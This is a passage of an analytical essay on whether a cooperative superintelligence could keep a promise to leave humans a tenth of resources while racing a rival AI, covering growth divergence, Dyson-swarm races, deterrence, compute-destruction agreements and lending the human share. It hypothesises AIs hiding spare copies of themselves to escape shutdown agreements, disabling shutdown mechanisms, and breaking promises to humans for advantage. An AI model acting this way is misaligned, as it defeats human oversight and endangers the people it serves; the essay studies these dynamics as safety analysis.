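Countries that trade freely grow as a bloc. If the United States has 25% of world output, the other countries can trade among themselves and outgrow it with their 75%. A country can outgrow the rest of the world on its own only if it starts with more than half of world output. AIs likewise gain an advantage by finding trading partners. Suppose a third AI with 0.2 units of resources trades with the cooperative AI and refuses to trade with the rival. Together the partners have 1.1 units against the rival's 1.0, so the rival falls behind, although the partners could later split in the same way.

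Humans could also become partners by putting their tenth to work and trading with the cooperative AI. Together they would have as much as the rival and keep pace with it. The AI falls behind because the human share is unused, not because humans own it. But humans would probably have to hire AIs to run their industry at a competitive speed, so their share would no longer be untouched.

Relying on other people's products is a weaker obstacle to outgrowing them. No country can make advanced chips alone without a huge loss of productivity, so a sudden end to trade would hurt everyone. Forethought considers a case where it cuts every country's output to a third, and argues that a leading country might still accept this, or withdraw from trade gradually, because fast growth would soon make up the loss. Even if growth had to make up the whole loss, Forethought's formula implies that the same divergence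 would still happen but take three times as long.

AIs would depend on one another most at the beginning, when one might control the chip factories and another the power stations. Once an AI can make almost anything from rock and sunlight, it has little need for its rival's products, so this dependence probably protects a cooperative AI only in the early years.

Forethought is least sure about the effect of copying. Countries behind the leader can buy, steal or reverse-engineer technologies that the leader had to discover, which helped Japan and China catch up in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power to answer. According to Forethought, the announcement alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A government that wanted to prevent copying would have to stop its own companies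 from selling abroad, guard against spies and hackers, and keep foreigners from getting any of its robots or chips. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading.

An AI could make that effort more easily than a country because it has no exporters to overrule, and Forethought notes that even a company would be better coordinated than a government. But a rival superintelligence would be much better at copying than any country is, and might need only a glimpse of a machine to work out how to build one. If growth accelerates because technology improves, and both AIs always have the same technology, they grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at 0.9. Copying would not help a cooperative AI that relied on a technological lead to make its promise safe, because its rival could copy too.

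The outgrowing argument seems stronger for AIs than for countries, since AIs would be better coordinated and would soon need less from one another. It is strongest when there are only two AIs. With several AIs of similar size, a cooperative AI's choice of trading partners could easily matter more than the tenth it leaves to humans.

### The race to collect the Sun's energy

So far the AIs have grown by making better use of what they have, but they can also take what nobody owns yet, most of which is in space. Forethought points out that a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by seizing the solar system's energy. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could seize over 90% of the new resources or only about 60%. A 2013 engineering plan helps show how a small lead could become a much larger share.

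Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated how quickly automated machines could use the planet Mercury to build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit around the Sun. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A third of the sunlight the collectors catch becomes usable energy, and a tenth of this energy lifts material into space. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and the machines need five years to process it and put the collectors in the right orbits. The new collectors beam power back to Mercury so the machines can lift more material.

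On these assumptions, the first square kilometre of collectors powers the launch, over five years, of enough material for roughly 670 square kilometres more. The launched material takes another five years to start working, so growth settles at a little under threefold a year. Mercury is used up after 31 years and 85 days. Armstrong and Sandberg say most of its mass is removed in the last four years, which at this growth rate is about 98 or 99%.

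Once growth is steady, a builder that is four years ahead has about 50 to 80 times as many collectors as a follower using the same methods. The follower would have to start with 50 to 80 times the leader's original investment to catch up. If both are mining Mercury, the leader gets 98 or 99% of the planet.

A cooperative AI could keep its promise and fall much less than four years behind. Setting aside a tenth of its first solar panels would delay it by five or six weeks. Setting aside a tenth of every batch of collectors would delay it by about seven months. But the swarm nearly triples every year, so after that seven-month delay the AI would have only a little over half as many collectors as its rival when the rival finished.

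Leaving a tenth of Mercury's rock in the ground doesn't slow the AI for the first thirty years, because there is more rock than its machines can lift. It slows the AI only in the last few weeks. Leaving a share of the sunlight doesn't slow it either until the swarm is nearly complete, because most sunlight would go to waste before then anyway. During the race, a promise about raw matter and sunlight would therefore slow the AI far less than one about machines and output. But a rival can mine whatever rock the AI leaves alone, so the AI would have to guard it.

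The 31-year timetable may be far too short. Late in the process, much of the Sun's output goes to Mercury to power the launches, and a good deal of that energy turns into heat. According to *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the surface would reach about 97,000 kelvin if all of that energy became heat, but the most heat-resistant material known melts at around 4,000. A surface at 4,000 kelvin gives off heat fast enough for machines to dismantle the planet in about 50 years. At 2,000 kelvin, roughly where Mercury's own rock and iron melt, the job takes over 800 years. The essay estimates that overheating would become a problem about two decades into the plan.

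Asteroids would avoid part of this problem because they are spread out and can each shed their own heat. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that would be enough for collectors a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. Armstrong and Sandberg think the most likely design is a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held up by struts.

Overheating would also shrink the advantage of going first. Once the leader can't launch material any faster, it adds collectors at a steady rate, and a follower with its own supply of rock can start to catch up.

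The plan could also be too slow, because five years is a long time for a superintelligence to process a load of rock. A better method could matter more than a head start. If a latecomer began four years after the leader with the same square kilometre of panels, but processed material twice as fast, it would overtake the leader after about five years.

### When the resources run out

An economy stops growing once it has used everything within reach, which gives an AI that fell behind a chance to catch up. In the earlier example with k = 0.1, suppose that each AI has its own half of the solar system, which can support an economy of 100. The rival reaches 100 at t = 9.9 and has to stop. The cooperative AI is only at 8.3 by then, but it keeps growing until it reaches 90 at t = 11, and leaves the last tenth of its half to humans. The ratio of its economy to the rival's is then back at 0.9, where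 it started.

This recovery depends on who owns the unused resources. If they belong to whoever arrives first, the rival takes more than its own half, and by t = 11 there may be little left for the cooperative AI or for humans. Forethought likewise expects countries that fall behind to catch up once technology reaches its limits, unless the leader has taken the solar system by then.

AIs might keep competing for resources even after a Dyson swarm is finished. *On Eating the Sun* argues that they would take apart the Sun, because it contains nearly all the mass within four light-years and mass can be made into computers. AIs acting as one might hesitate to do something so hard to reverse, though the essay predicts that they would eventually go ahead. Competing AIs would have a strong reason to hurry, since more computers would give each an advantage over the others. The essay estimates that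 at least half the Sun will probably be dismantled within 10,000 years. It offers no engineering plan, so the date is little more than a guess, but the argument about competition is relevant to any promise that covers a tenth of all matter, including the Sun's.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete Dyson swarm would collect enough of the Sun's energy in about six hours to launch probes to more than 700 million galaxies at 80% of the speed of light. An AI that finished its swarm seven months after a rival could still reach those galaxies first if its probes were faster. At 99% of the speed of light, they would overtake the rival's probes in about two and a half years.

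Within the solar system, the cooperative AI is in most danger just before the rival runs out of room to grow. At t = 9.9, the rival has twelve times the AI's resources, and the AI needs another 1.1 units of time to catch up. If the rival can conquer it before then, it never will. The AI can prevent this without matching its rival if it can ensure that the rival would lose more from an attack than it would gain until then.

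## How defensive build-ups provoke rivals, and how much deterrence needs

A rival will see whatever a cooperative AI builds for deterrence and will have to guess its purpose. A launcher looks the same whether its owner plans to send up solar collectors, fend off an attack or start one.

Political scientists call this problem the security dilemma. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) defines it as a situation in which much of what a state does to protect itself makes other states less safe. Britain once needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Other states had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended.

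### Railways, launchers and computers

Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two things. One is the offence-defence balance, or how much it costs to attack successfully compared with how much it costs to defend. Jervis asks whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack, and whether it does better to strike first or to wait. The other is whether observers can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. Together they produce four situations:

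| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| **Observers can't tell them apart** | Peaceful states arm like aggressors, and a crisis tempts everyone to strike first. | States still alarm one another, but all of them can be fairly safe with modest forces. |
| **Observers can tell them apart** | Peaceful states can arm without threatening anyone, and aggressors give warning, but attacks may succeed. | Peaceful states have no reason to buy offensive weapons, and may have no security problem at all. |

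Jervis thinks that most of history belongs in the top right. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left, because its leaders believed that attack was easier than defense. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but they had already planned and armed on that belief. Superintelligences that had never fought a war would also have to act on a guess about whether attack or defense was easier.

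Computing power, energy and launch capacity all belong in the top row. A computer that designs mining robots can design weapons instead without looking any different from the outside. The beams that would power the mining of Mercury that Armstrong and Sandberg propose could presumably also burn through a rival's thin collectors, and the launchers could throw projectiles as easily as building material.

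Railways once caused the same trouble. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memo about building a line to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memo, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it alone built a line, while Russia would gain an offensive advantage if it alone did. If both built, Britain would spend a lot of money and be no better off, but the memo still favoured building because that was preferable to letting Russia build alone. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

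Inspections could help, but they work badly for general-purpose technology. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite earlier research that found arms control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to distinguish from its civilian ones and the economy doesn't depend on it. Otherwise, inspectors need so much access to verify compliance that they also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman conclude that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about a treaty against developing superintelligence, because such a project would stand out and no economy would rely on superintelligence yet. Neither reason holds once superintelligences exist and run the economy. A cooperative AI that wanted to prove its peaceful intentions might then have to open its computers to a rival looking for weaknesses.

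Some defences are easier to recognise as defensive. Jervis's clearest examples are fortifications and warning systems, which can't invade anyone. An AI could likewise bury its computers deep inside asteroids and surround them with sensors. But even forts can help an aggressor by protecting one border while its army crosses another.

### A race between two AIs that want only to be safe

Suppose two AIs each control resources of 1 and want only to be safe. The cooperative AI has promised humans a tenth of its resources, and its rival has promised nothing. Neither plans to attack, but neither can prove it, so each wants a 90% chance of holding out if attacked. Under the contest function with k = 5, each would need 1.55 times the other's forces to have that chance.

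The rival first builds launchers worth 0.1, perhaps only to mine Mercury. The cooperative AI knows that launchers can carry weapons, so it builds defences worth 0.155, which it can't prove are harmless either. The rival now faces a force about one and a half times the size of its own, and its chance of surviving an attack falls to 10%. In response, the rival expands its force to 0.24. The cooperative AI then goes to 0.37, the rival to 0.58, and the cooperative AI to 0.90, which is everything it has except the human share. The rival would need 1.40 to feel safe, but it has only 1 and uses all of it.

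The cooperative AI now has a 37% chance of surviving a war that neither side wanted, and it could raise this to 50% by taking the human share. The argument against the promise therefore holds even if the rival isn't hostile. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, a 1997 article, similarly describes Jervis's "spiral model" as a process in which states that seek only security end up competing.

The race dies out if defence is easier than attack. If each unit of defence counts as much as three units of attack, a side needs only 0.52 times the other's forces for a 90% chance of holding out. Launchers worth 0.1 then call for defences worth 0.052. The rival would need just 0.027 to be safe from those, and it already has more. Jervis explains that, in general, when defence takes fewer resources than attack, each response is smaller than the increase that provoked it.

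Jervis adds the condition that both sides have reasonable security requirements. With the same threefold advantage, a 99% chance of holding out requires 0.84 times the rival's forces, but a 99.9% chance requires 1.33 times, so forces again grow at every step. An AI with plans for the next billion years might well consider a 0.1% risk of destruction too high.

Two AIs like these would both have preferred not to race. Katzke and Futerman, writing about states, call such a situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each side gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a side should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too, so even weak evidence of good intentions could be enough.

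This reasoning fails against a power maximiser, an agent that values growth and control for their own sake. In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Carlsmith calls such agents locusts and says they love building weapons. They would not want to avoid the race, so the cooperative AI would have nothing to offer them in return for stopping.

### What a defender's advantage does to the human share

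The contest function can include the offence-defence balance if we multiply the defender's resources by a number d:

p = (dm)ᵏ / ((dm)ᵏ + rᵏ)

With d = 3, each unit of defence again counts as three units of attack. The table gives the cooperative AI's chance of holding out against an equal rival that uses everything it has.

| Human share h | k = 1, no advantage | k = 1, d = 3 | k = 5, no advantage | k = 5, d = 3 |
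|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.993 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 0.988 |
| 50% | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.88 |

When k = 5, an AI that leaves half its resources to humans goes from almost certain defeat to an 88% chance of holding out. Decisiveness made generous promises dangerous in the earlier calculations, but here it helps the AI, because a high k favours whichever side is stronger after the multiplier. Without the promise, the AI would hold out more than 99% of the time, so promising half its resources still lowers its chance by 11 percentage points, while promising a tenth lowers it by only 0.3.

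If the threefold advantage goes to attackers instead, with k = 5, an AI that waits for an attack survives 0.4% of the time when it has kept everything and 0.2% when it has set aside a tenth. If it strikes first, it wins more than 99% of the time in either case. Breaking the promise would therefore make it almost no safer, while attacking first would make it much safer. The promise of a tenth is most dangerous to keep when neither attack nor defence has much of an advantage. When attack is much easier, war is probably a bigger danger to humans than a broken promise.

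### Would attack or defence be easier?

Drexler, the main optimist, argues in his essay *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* that AI will make it possible to design and build complex systems very quickly and in huge numbers. Rival powers could then agree to deploy defences on an enormous scale and check that nobody was building the means to attack. He considers the phrase "defense-dominant technologies" misleading because it assumes that both sides build roughly as much for attack as for defence, and he expects the quantities to be very unequal.

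In the contest function, this would lower r rather than raise d. If inspections limit the rival's attack forces to a tenth of its resources, a cooperative AI that has set aside half of its own holds out more than 99.9% of the time with k = 5, even if defence has no advantage unit for unit. Drexler's defensive stability would therefore allow a very generous promise, but it depends on the rival's consent and on inspectors who can recognise an attack force.

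*Coercive Cooperation*, another of Drexler's essays, says that AI can provide such inspections, and that this would move rivals from the most dangerous situation in Jervis's scheme to the most stable. In its illustrative payoffs, two powers that both choose defensive stability get 95 each. If one seeks domination while the other cooperates, the winner gets 100 and the loser −100. If both seek domination, each gets an uncertain payoff between those extremes.

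Taken literally, these numbers make undetected cheating slightly better than honesty, at 100 versus 95. But if discovery leads to an open race, worth 0 on average, a cheat with more than a 5% chance of discovery does worse than an honest partner, so even quite imperfect inspections could deter cheating. The small gap depends on Drexler's argument about abundance, which doesn't apply to an AI that always wants more.

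Drexler also concedes that while the outcome of a conflict is so uncertain, seeking deterrence is in practice indistinguishable from seeking superiority. The cooperative AI would have to get through that period before reaching the stability he describes.

People often say in conversation that they are sure war in space would favour defenders, but Carlsmith is surprised that anyone could be sure. If they are wrong, a small force won't protect an AI from power maximisers, and the AI will have to build up a large arsenal. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's published talk puts the chance of a defensive advantage at roughly 80%, and so estimates that leaving power maximisers entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value.

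We can put that guess into the contest function by assuming an 80% chance that d = 3 and a 20% chance that neither side has an advantage, with k = 5. The AI then holds out 90% of the time if it keeps everything, 87% if it leaves humans a tenth and 71% if it leaves them half. Nearly all of the three-point drop from leaving humans a tenth comes from the 20% chance that the optimists are wrong.

The answer could also differ between the solar system and other galaxies. Jervis observes that oceans and mountains help defenders, and that anarchy would be much less of a problem if all states were self-sufficient islands. Galaxies are somewhat like islands, but AIs in the solar system would share one Sun and depend on fragile collectors around it. An AI could therefore have good reason to expect long-term safety and still face serious danger in its first few decades.

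Another argument for pessimism is that defenders who obey the law are at a disadvantage. An attacker can break into other people's servers, steal money to hire helpers and take resources without asking. It also needs to succeed only once, whether with a computer virus, a biological one or disinformation, while the defender has to stop every kind of attack. An AI with an 88% chance of holding out in each of five independent areas has only a 53% chance of holding out in all of them.

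Lawful defenders on Earth today also have advantages, such as public trust, legitimate income and help from the authorities. Rival superintelligences might have no authorities to help them, but they would also face no laws against self-defence, and the main restriction on the cooperative AI would be its own promise. The need to defend everything at once is the more serious part of the argument, because it applies with or without laws.

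### Deterrence that doesn't have to match the rival

In these calculations, the AI deters its rival by being able to defeat an attack. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, and the forces it requires grow with the rival's. With deterrence by punishment, the defender may be unable to stop an attack, but enough of its forces would survive to make the attacker regret it.

Nuclear weapons are the standard example. Jervis, writing during the Cold War, notes that neither superpower could protect its cities, but each could destroy the other's after absorbing a first strike. The United States spent less than 1% of its national income on deterring a direct attack. Land-based missiles can destroy each other in their silos, so each side has to watch the other's numbers. With missile submarines, the size of the rival's missile force hardly mattered, because a submarine's missiles can't find and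 sink other submarines. One side could build many more submarines without reducing the other's ability to retaliate.

A cooperative AI that could do the same would have plenty to spare for humans. Suppose it could deter any attack as long as weapons worth 1% of its resources would survive to retaliate. If a tenth of its weapons would survive a surprise attack, it needs to spend 10% of its resources on them. It can then leave humans half of everything, and its rival can double in size without the AI needing more weapons. But if only a hundredth would survive, it needs to spend all its resources on weapons. Its safety depends on how well it can hide and protect them, and a rival that kept growing could spend more on searching for them. Hiding them could be difficult in space, where anything that uses energy gives off heat.

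Punishment would be most useful to an AI that had temporarily fallen far behind, as in the earlier growth example, where the rival runs out of room to grow when it has twelve times the AI's resources. Denial would almost always fail at that point. With k = 5 and a threefold advantage for defenders, the AI would hold out about 0.1% of the time. But conquering the AI's half of the solar system would at most double what the rival could eventually have. If retaliation would certainly destroy more than half of the enlarged total, the rival does better not to attack. A rival with logarithmic utility, which would never risk losing everything, would be even easier to deter.

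The damage also has to last. At the growth rate in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, a rival that lost nine-tenths of its solar collectors could replace them in a little over two years if it still had the material. That delay could be ruinous if a third AI was waiting to take advantage, but otherwise the rival might accept it. Punishment works best against something the rival can't rebuild, such as the computers that hold its only copies of itself.

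Protecting the human share this way is harder than protecting the AI. *Coercive Cooperation* uses the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. A country that says it will defend its own territory is giving a warning, because everyone expects it to do so anyway. A country that promises a nuclear strike if someone attacks its ally is making a threat, and others may doubt that it would take the risk. The human share is more like the ally. A rival might believe that the AI would fight to the death for its own computers but doubt that it would do the same for a tenth of the asteroid belt that it isn't using.

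The rival could also take that tenth one asteroid at a time. Jervis discusses a similar objection to relying on a fixed nuclear force, that an enemy could wear it down through limited strikes, none of them worth an all-out response. Jervis replies that an enemy will not risk such strikes unless it is confident the response will also be limited. That reply is reasonable when the target is a state's own missile force, but much weaker when the target is an asteroid that belongs to someone else. A cooperative AI would probably need ordinary defences around the human share as well as a hidden force to protect itself.

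Strong defences can weaken the threat of punishment. Jervis notes that when peace rests on retaliation, defences for a state's own cities become offensive weapons, because a state that no longer fears retaliation is free to attack. The mass defences that Drexler recommends could therefore be very dangerous if one AI completed them long before the other.

### Threatening to destroy computers

States might deter one another by threatening the computers that AI runs on. In 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI could expect them to sabotage its project before it succeeded. To keep deterrence stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, put data centres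 far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. A state can deter a rival without matching its AI, because wrecking a data centre takes far fewer resources than building one.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, goes further and recommends that states make their computers easy to destroy. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 and deliberately adopt mutually assured compute destruction. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, America puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China puts its own in Canada. Each country's chips must also keep receiving encrypted "continue" messages from the other country. If one country breaks the agreement, the other stops the messages and destroys the data centres.

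Forethought has some sympathy for the plan but sees three weaknesses. The victim might not detect cheating in time, because the deal allows computing power to keep growing, and a secret burst of AI progress could be over in days. The cheat might also disable the shutdown mechanism or send troops to guard its data centres. Forethought worries most that the victim would be too afraid to destroy the cheat's data centres, because it would then expect to lose its own and, later in the scenario, most of its factories and robots too.

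This last problem is serious because fear of retaliation, which prevents attacks in nuclear deterrence, here stops the victim from enforcing the agreement. China would have a further reason to hesitate, because by Forethought's figures the destruction would increase America's lead in computing power from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the attack without human approval. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also make false alarms much more dangerous.

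False alarms are a central concern of the critics. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that radar can detect a missile launch, but a dangerous burst of AI progress gives no such clear signal, and experts might disagree about whether one was under way. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction, and that a country less dependent on AI chips could start the destruction just to gain an advantage. A reply from the plan's side says that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that exposed data centres, unlike nuclear forces that can survive an attack, could tempt a rival to strike first. That seems right, and Jervis saw the same danger in unprotected missiles.

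Two superintelligences might manage such an arrangement better than two governments. They could watch each other continuously and respond in seconds. Each would also have more at stake, since an AI that lost all its computers would be dead. For the same reason, each would be tempted to hide a spare copy of itself somewhere in the solar system, and a single hidden computer could ruin the agreement.

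If the human share included a tenth of all computing power, and the AIs destroyed each other's computers, humans would own most of what was left. Any AI with a surviving copy of itself could try to seize those computers and recover before its rivals. The AIs would therefore want to make the human share as easy to destroy as their own computers, or at least keep other AIs from using it.

Without such an agreement or a well-hidden force, a cooperative AI has to match its rival unit for unit. It may need to do so only for the few decades before its defences are ready, but during that time the human share is its only large unused reserve.

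## Using the human share for defence now and repaying it later

A cooperative AI that needs more defences could borrow the human share and repay it once the danger has passed. It would compete exactly as a selfish AI does and behave differently only after winning. If this works, the AI never has to choose between its promise and its safety. This strategy comes from a debate about colonising other galaxies, and it is probably the best reply to the argument that rivals undermine the promise.

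### The Eudaimonians and the Locusts

Shulman made the case in 2012 with two imaginary civilisations that start colonising an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well, even though the Locusts spend nothing on happiness, because the Eudaimonians can expand at nearly full speed until they reach the most distant galaxies within range, and only then start making people happy.

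Their one handicap is that their probes have to carry an instruction to do this. A probe that copies itself at every stop already carries an AI, star maps and a library of technology, and Shulman guesses that the instruction would add perhaps a billionth to this data. Engines, fuel and factories weigh far more than the data, so the instruction might slow the probe by only a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or less than four days at the speed of light. Chance differences in the distances between stars would matter far more.

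This handicap is harmless only because the expansion of our universe limits both civilisations to galaxies within a few billion light years, so the race ends before the Locusts' advantage becomes large. In an endless universe, the faster civilisation would eventually surround the slower one and take almost everything beyond it. Shulman also assumes that the instruction survives billions of years of copying, which is plausible because computers can compare several copies and correct errors.

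An untouched fraction would slow an AI far more than an instruction does. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, considers two groups that have the same technology and start from the same place. The group with more resources can send probes of the same mass to the same destinations and use its surplus to make them faster, so it arrives first everywhere. The speed of the probes is

v = c√(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light and f is the fraction of its mass that a group makes into probes, with the rest turned into energy to launch them. If the rival makes 27% of its mass into probes, they travel at 96.3% of the speed of light. A cooperative AI that has set aside a tenth must use 30% of what remains to build the same probes, which then travel at 95.4%. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, they reach a galaxy a billion light years away nearly ten million years after the rival's. If the AI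 borrows the tenth instead, they arrive at the same time.

### When a generous AI can't copy its rival

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave the general idea behind Shulman's argument its usual name. The assumption is that for any strategy an AI with bad values could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources could use an analogous one and gain about as much. "Stealing" a strategy here means copying it. The influence has to be flexible, so that the humans can later use it for whatever they want. Applied to the fair-share promise, the assumption implies that a cooperative AI can match an equal rival as long as it may use the human share in the meantime.

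Carlsmith's 2025 talk lists several ways the assumption could fail that matter for a promise to humans. One is that moral constraints leave an AI with fewer strategies, since it won't lie, cheat or steal. A loan removes one of these constraints, because the AI can use the human share without breaking its promise if humans have agreed. But the AI still can't copy a rival's threats. Suppose the rival threatens to start a war on Earth, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, unless the AI hands over a fifth of its resources. If the AI values human survival three times as much as all its resources, refusing loses it the equivalent of 30% of its resources on average and giving in loses it 20%, so it gives in. The same threat would have no effect on a rival that didn't care whether humans lived.

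Having to protect humans is another weakness that the rival may not share. An AI can scatter copies of itself and move them unpredictably, but people need a habitable planet, and any rival can calculate where Earth will be. If guarding Earth takes 5% of the AI's resources on top of its other defences, then with k = 5, borrowing the whole human share raises its chance of winning to only 44%, instead of the 50% it would reach without having to guard Earth.

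Wei Dai, replying to Christiano's essay, argues that people make mistakes about how to get what they want, so an AI that respects their wishes may do worse than one that ignores them. Christiano answers that the wishes can be broad, such as a request to make money and keep the person in control of it. Humans who lend their share could similarly let the AI decide how to use it in the conflict and keep their claim to be repaid. They would lose less to their own mistakes but have less control over the share while the AI was using it.

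Christiano accepts that people who care less about the long term than their rivals could suffer a one-time disadvantage, but thinks this doesn't change the basic dynamics. That is right if growth is exponential, but under Forethought's formula even a one-time gap keeps widening. Any resources people insist on having at the start could therefore reduce the AI's safety far more than the same amount given to them later.

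Carlsmith considers power maximisers the hardest case. Even an AI that only wants paperclips would rather not waste galaxies on a race, but a power maximiser might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A cooperative AI that copied this strategy would have little left to share.

A simple example shows how large this disadvantage could be. Two AIs each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each burns some of what it owns and gets a share of the new galaxy equal to its share of the total burned. This is the contest function with k = 1 and p read as a share of the prize. If both want to own as much as possible at the end, each burns half of its holdings. They split the new galaxy evenly and finish with three-quarters of a galaxy each. If they had agreed not to race, each could have had a whole galaxy.

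Now suppose the rival is a power maximiser and burns everything it has. The cooperative AI does best if it burns about 41% of its own holdings, which wins it 29% of the new galaxy and leaves the rival with 71%. It could win half the new galaxy by burning everything too, but it would then own 0.5 galaxies in total instead of 0.59. Copying the rival's strategy would therefore make it worse off by its own standards.

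The AI may never meet such a rival. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to pick, from all possible values, the ones that would beat good values most easily. A real rival might have moral constraints or people to protect. But even if no rival is a power maximiser at the start, competition could produce one.

### Burning resources at the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson describes how colonists might land near a star, build up an industry and launch "seeds" towards more distant stars. He argues that because nobody can enforce property rights over stars not yet reached, only colonists with the fastest sustainable strategy tend to stay near the front. Colonists who stop to enjoy their gains fall behind. After many generations, those at the front act like power maximisers, whatever the first colonists wanted.

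*The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later essay by Hanson, describes life at this frontier as hard and without luxuries. Colonists use up each star's resources as fast as they can and ignore what happens there after their seeds have left. Those who fall behind take bigger and bigger risks to catch up. If they all put everything into the race, they leave behind wrecked seeds, abandoned colonies and few of the best resources, so an AI that meant to give humans their share from those resources could find little left. Hanson offers this forecast tentatively, giving at least a 5% chance that the essay's assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants.

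The same essay describes how colonists can sometimes avoid this problem by leaving a few settlers behind while still keeping up with the front for a long time. Hanson assumes that invading even a moderately developed settlement would use more resources than it gained. If so, the settlers can keep what they have indefinitely, and most of the territory behind the front ends up with the colonists who left settlers there.

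Hanson's reply to Shulman makes a similar point. Patient colonists who control a large part of the early frontier can end up with a large part of the resources nobody burns. But they must first compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use a star's resources for their own purposes only after the star has fallen too far behind to affect the front. Hanson thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person with that much patience. That seems right if the designers know how to give an AI lasting goals, but under Hanson's selection effect even a small lapse would matter, because a fleet that settled down slightly too early would lose its place at the front to one that never settled down.

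Sandberg expects the race to waste far less than Hanson does, mainly because Hanson's colonists make many short trips, and each trip gives the fastest another chance to pull ahead. Sandberg's probes can travel between galaxies in one journey, so selection has few generations in which to work. By Sandberg's formula, the mass of one solar system is enough to send thousands of tonnes of probes to every one of the 10²² stars within reach, at 96% of the speed of light. An AI that borrowed a tenth of the solar system for this race could repay it many times over from what it reached.

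Sandberg makes an exception for rivals whose probes already travel as fast as dust and radiation allow. These rivals can improve their chances only by launching more probes, which Sandberg compares to buying lottery tickets, and in principle they could use up any amount of resources doing so. The two-galaxy example is a case of this. Borrowing the human share for an ordinary race is therefore much safer than borrowing it for a race against a power maximiser whose probes already travel at top speed.

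### What humans can't lend

Humans can't lend the AI the survival floor, the resources they need to stay alive, because they would die before being repaid. Once the AI's industry has spread through the solar system, it would gain almost nothing from borrowing those resources anyway.

The AI would be most tempted to borrow the resources people need to survive at the beginning, while its factories are still on Earth and need the same land, water and electricity. If keeping everyone alive took a tenth of everything the AI could use, it would have a 37% chance against an equal rival with k = 5. It could reach 50% only by letting people die, which would defeat the purpose of the promise. It would do better to move its industry off Earth quickly, or to avoid a conflict until it had.

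Even the resources above the floor may not come back in the same form. The AI can return an asteroid it has used as a fortress, but not one it has turned into energy. Sandberg suggests that a group able to convert matter into energy could deter invaders by threatening to destroy its resources before anyone captured them. If the AI protected the borrowed share this way and carried out the threat, it would have to repay humans from other resources.

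Timing also affects what the share is worth. Sandberg cites earlier work which found that using resources too early, rather than saving them for the far future, could reduce their value by a factor of 10³⁰. Humans who planned to save most of their share for that era would lose little by waiting a few centuries for repayment, but they would lose enormously if the AI used up their share and could not replace it.

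### When the rest is worth lending

Suppose that humans keep the survival floor out of the loan and have to decide whether to lend everything else. If they keep their share, they still have it after a conflict only if the AI wins without it, which has a chance of p(h). If they lend it, the AI wins with a chance of p(0) and then repays them with a chance of q. Lending is better when q × p(0) is larger than p(h), or

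q > p(h) / p(0)

The table gives the lowest chance of repayment at which lending pays off, for two AIs that start with equal resources.

| Human share h | Chance of repayment needed, k = 1 | Chance of repayment needed, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 97% |
| 10% | 95% | 74% |
| 20% | 89% | 49% |
| 50% | 67% | 6% |

These illustrative figures depend on several assumptions. The rival certainly exists, uses everything it has and fights once. The AI puts the whole loan into defence and later repays all or none of it. Humans get nothing if the rival wins, and they get nothing from their share during the conflict, even if they keep it. Attitudes to risk make no difference, because both choices end with either the whole share or none of it.

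Humans should be much more willing to lend a large share than a small one. If setting aside half for them leaves the AI almost certain to lose, the promise of that half is worth little to them, so with k = 5 they should lend it even to an AI that will probably never repay it. If their share is a tenth and the conflict is noisy, they should lend it only if they are nearly sure of repayment.

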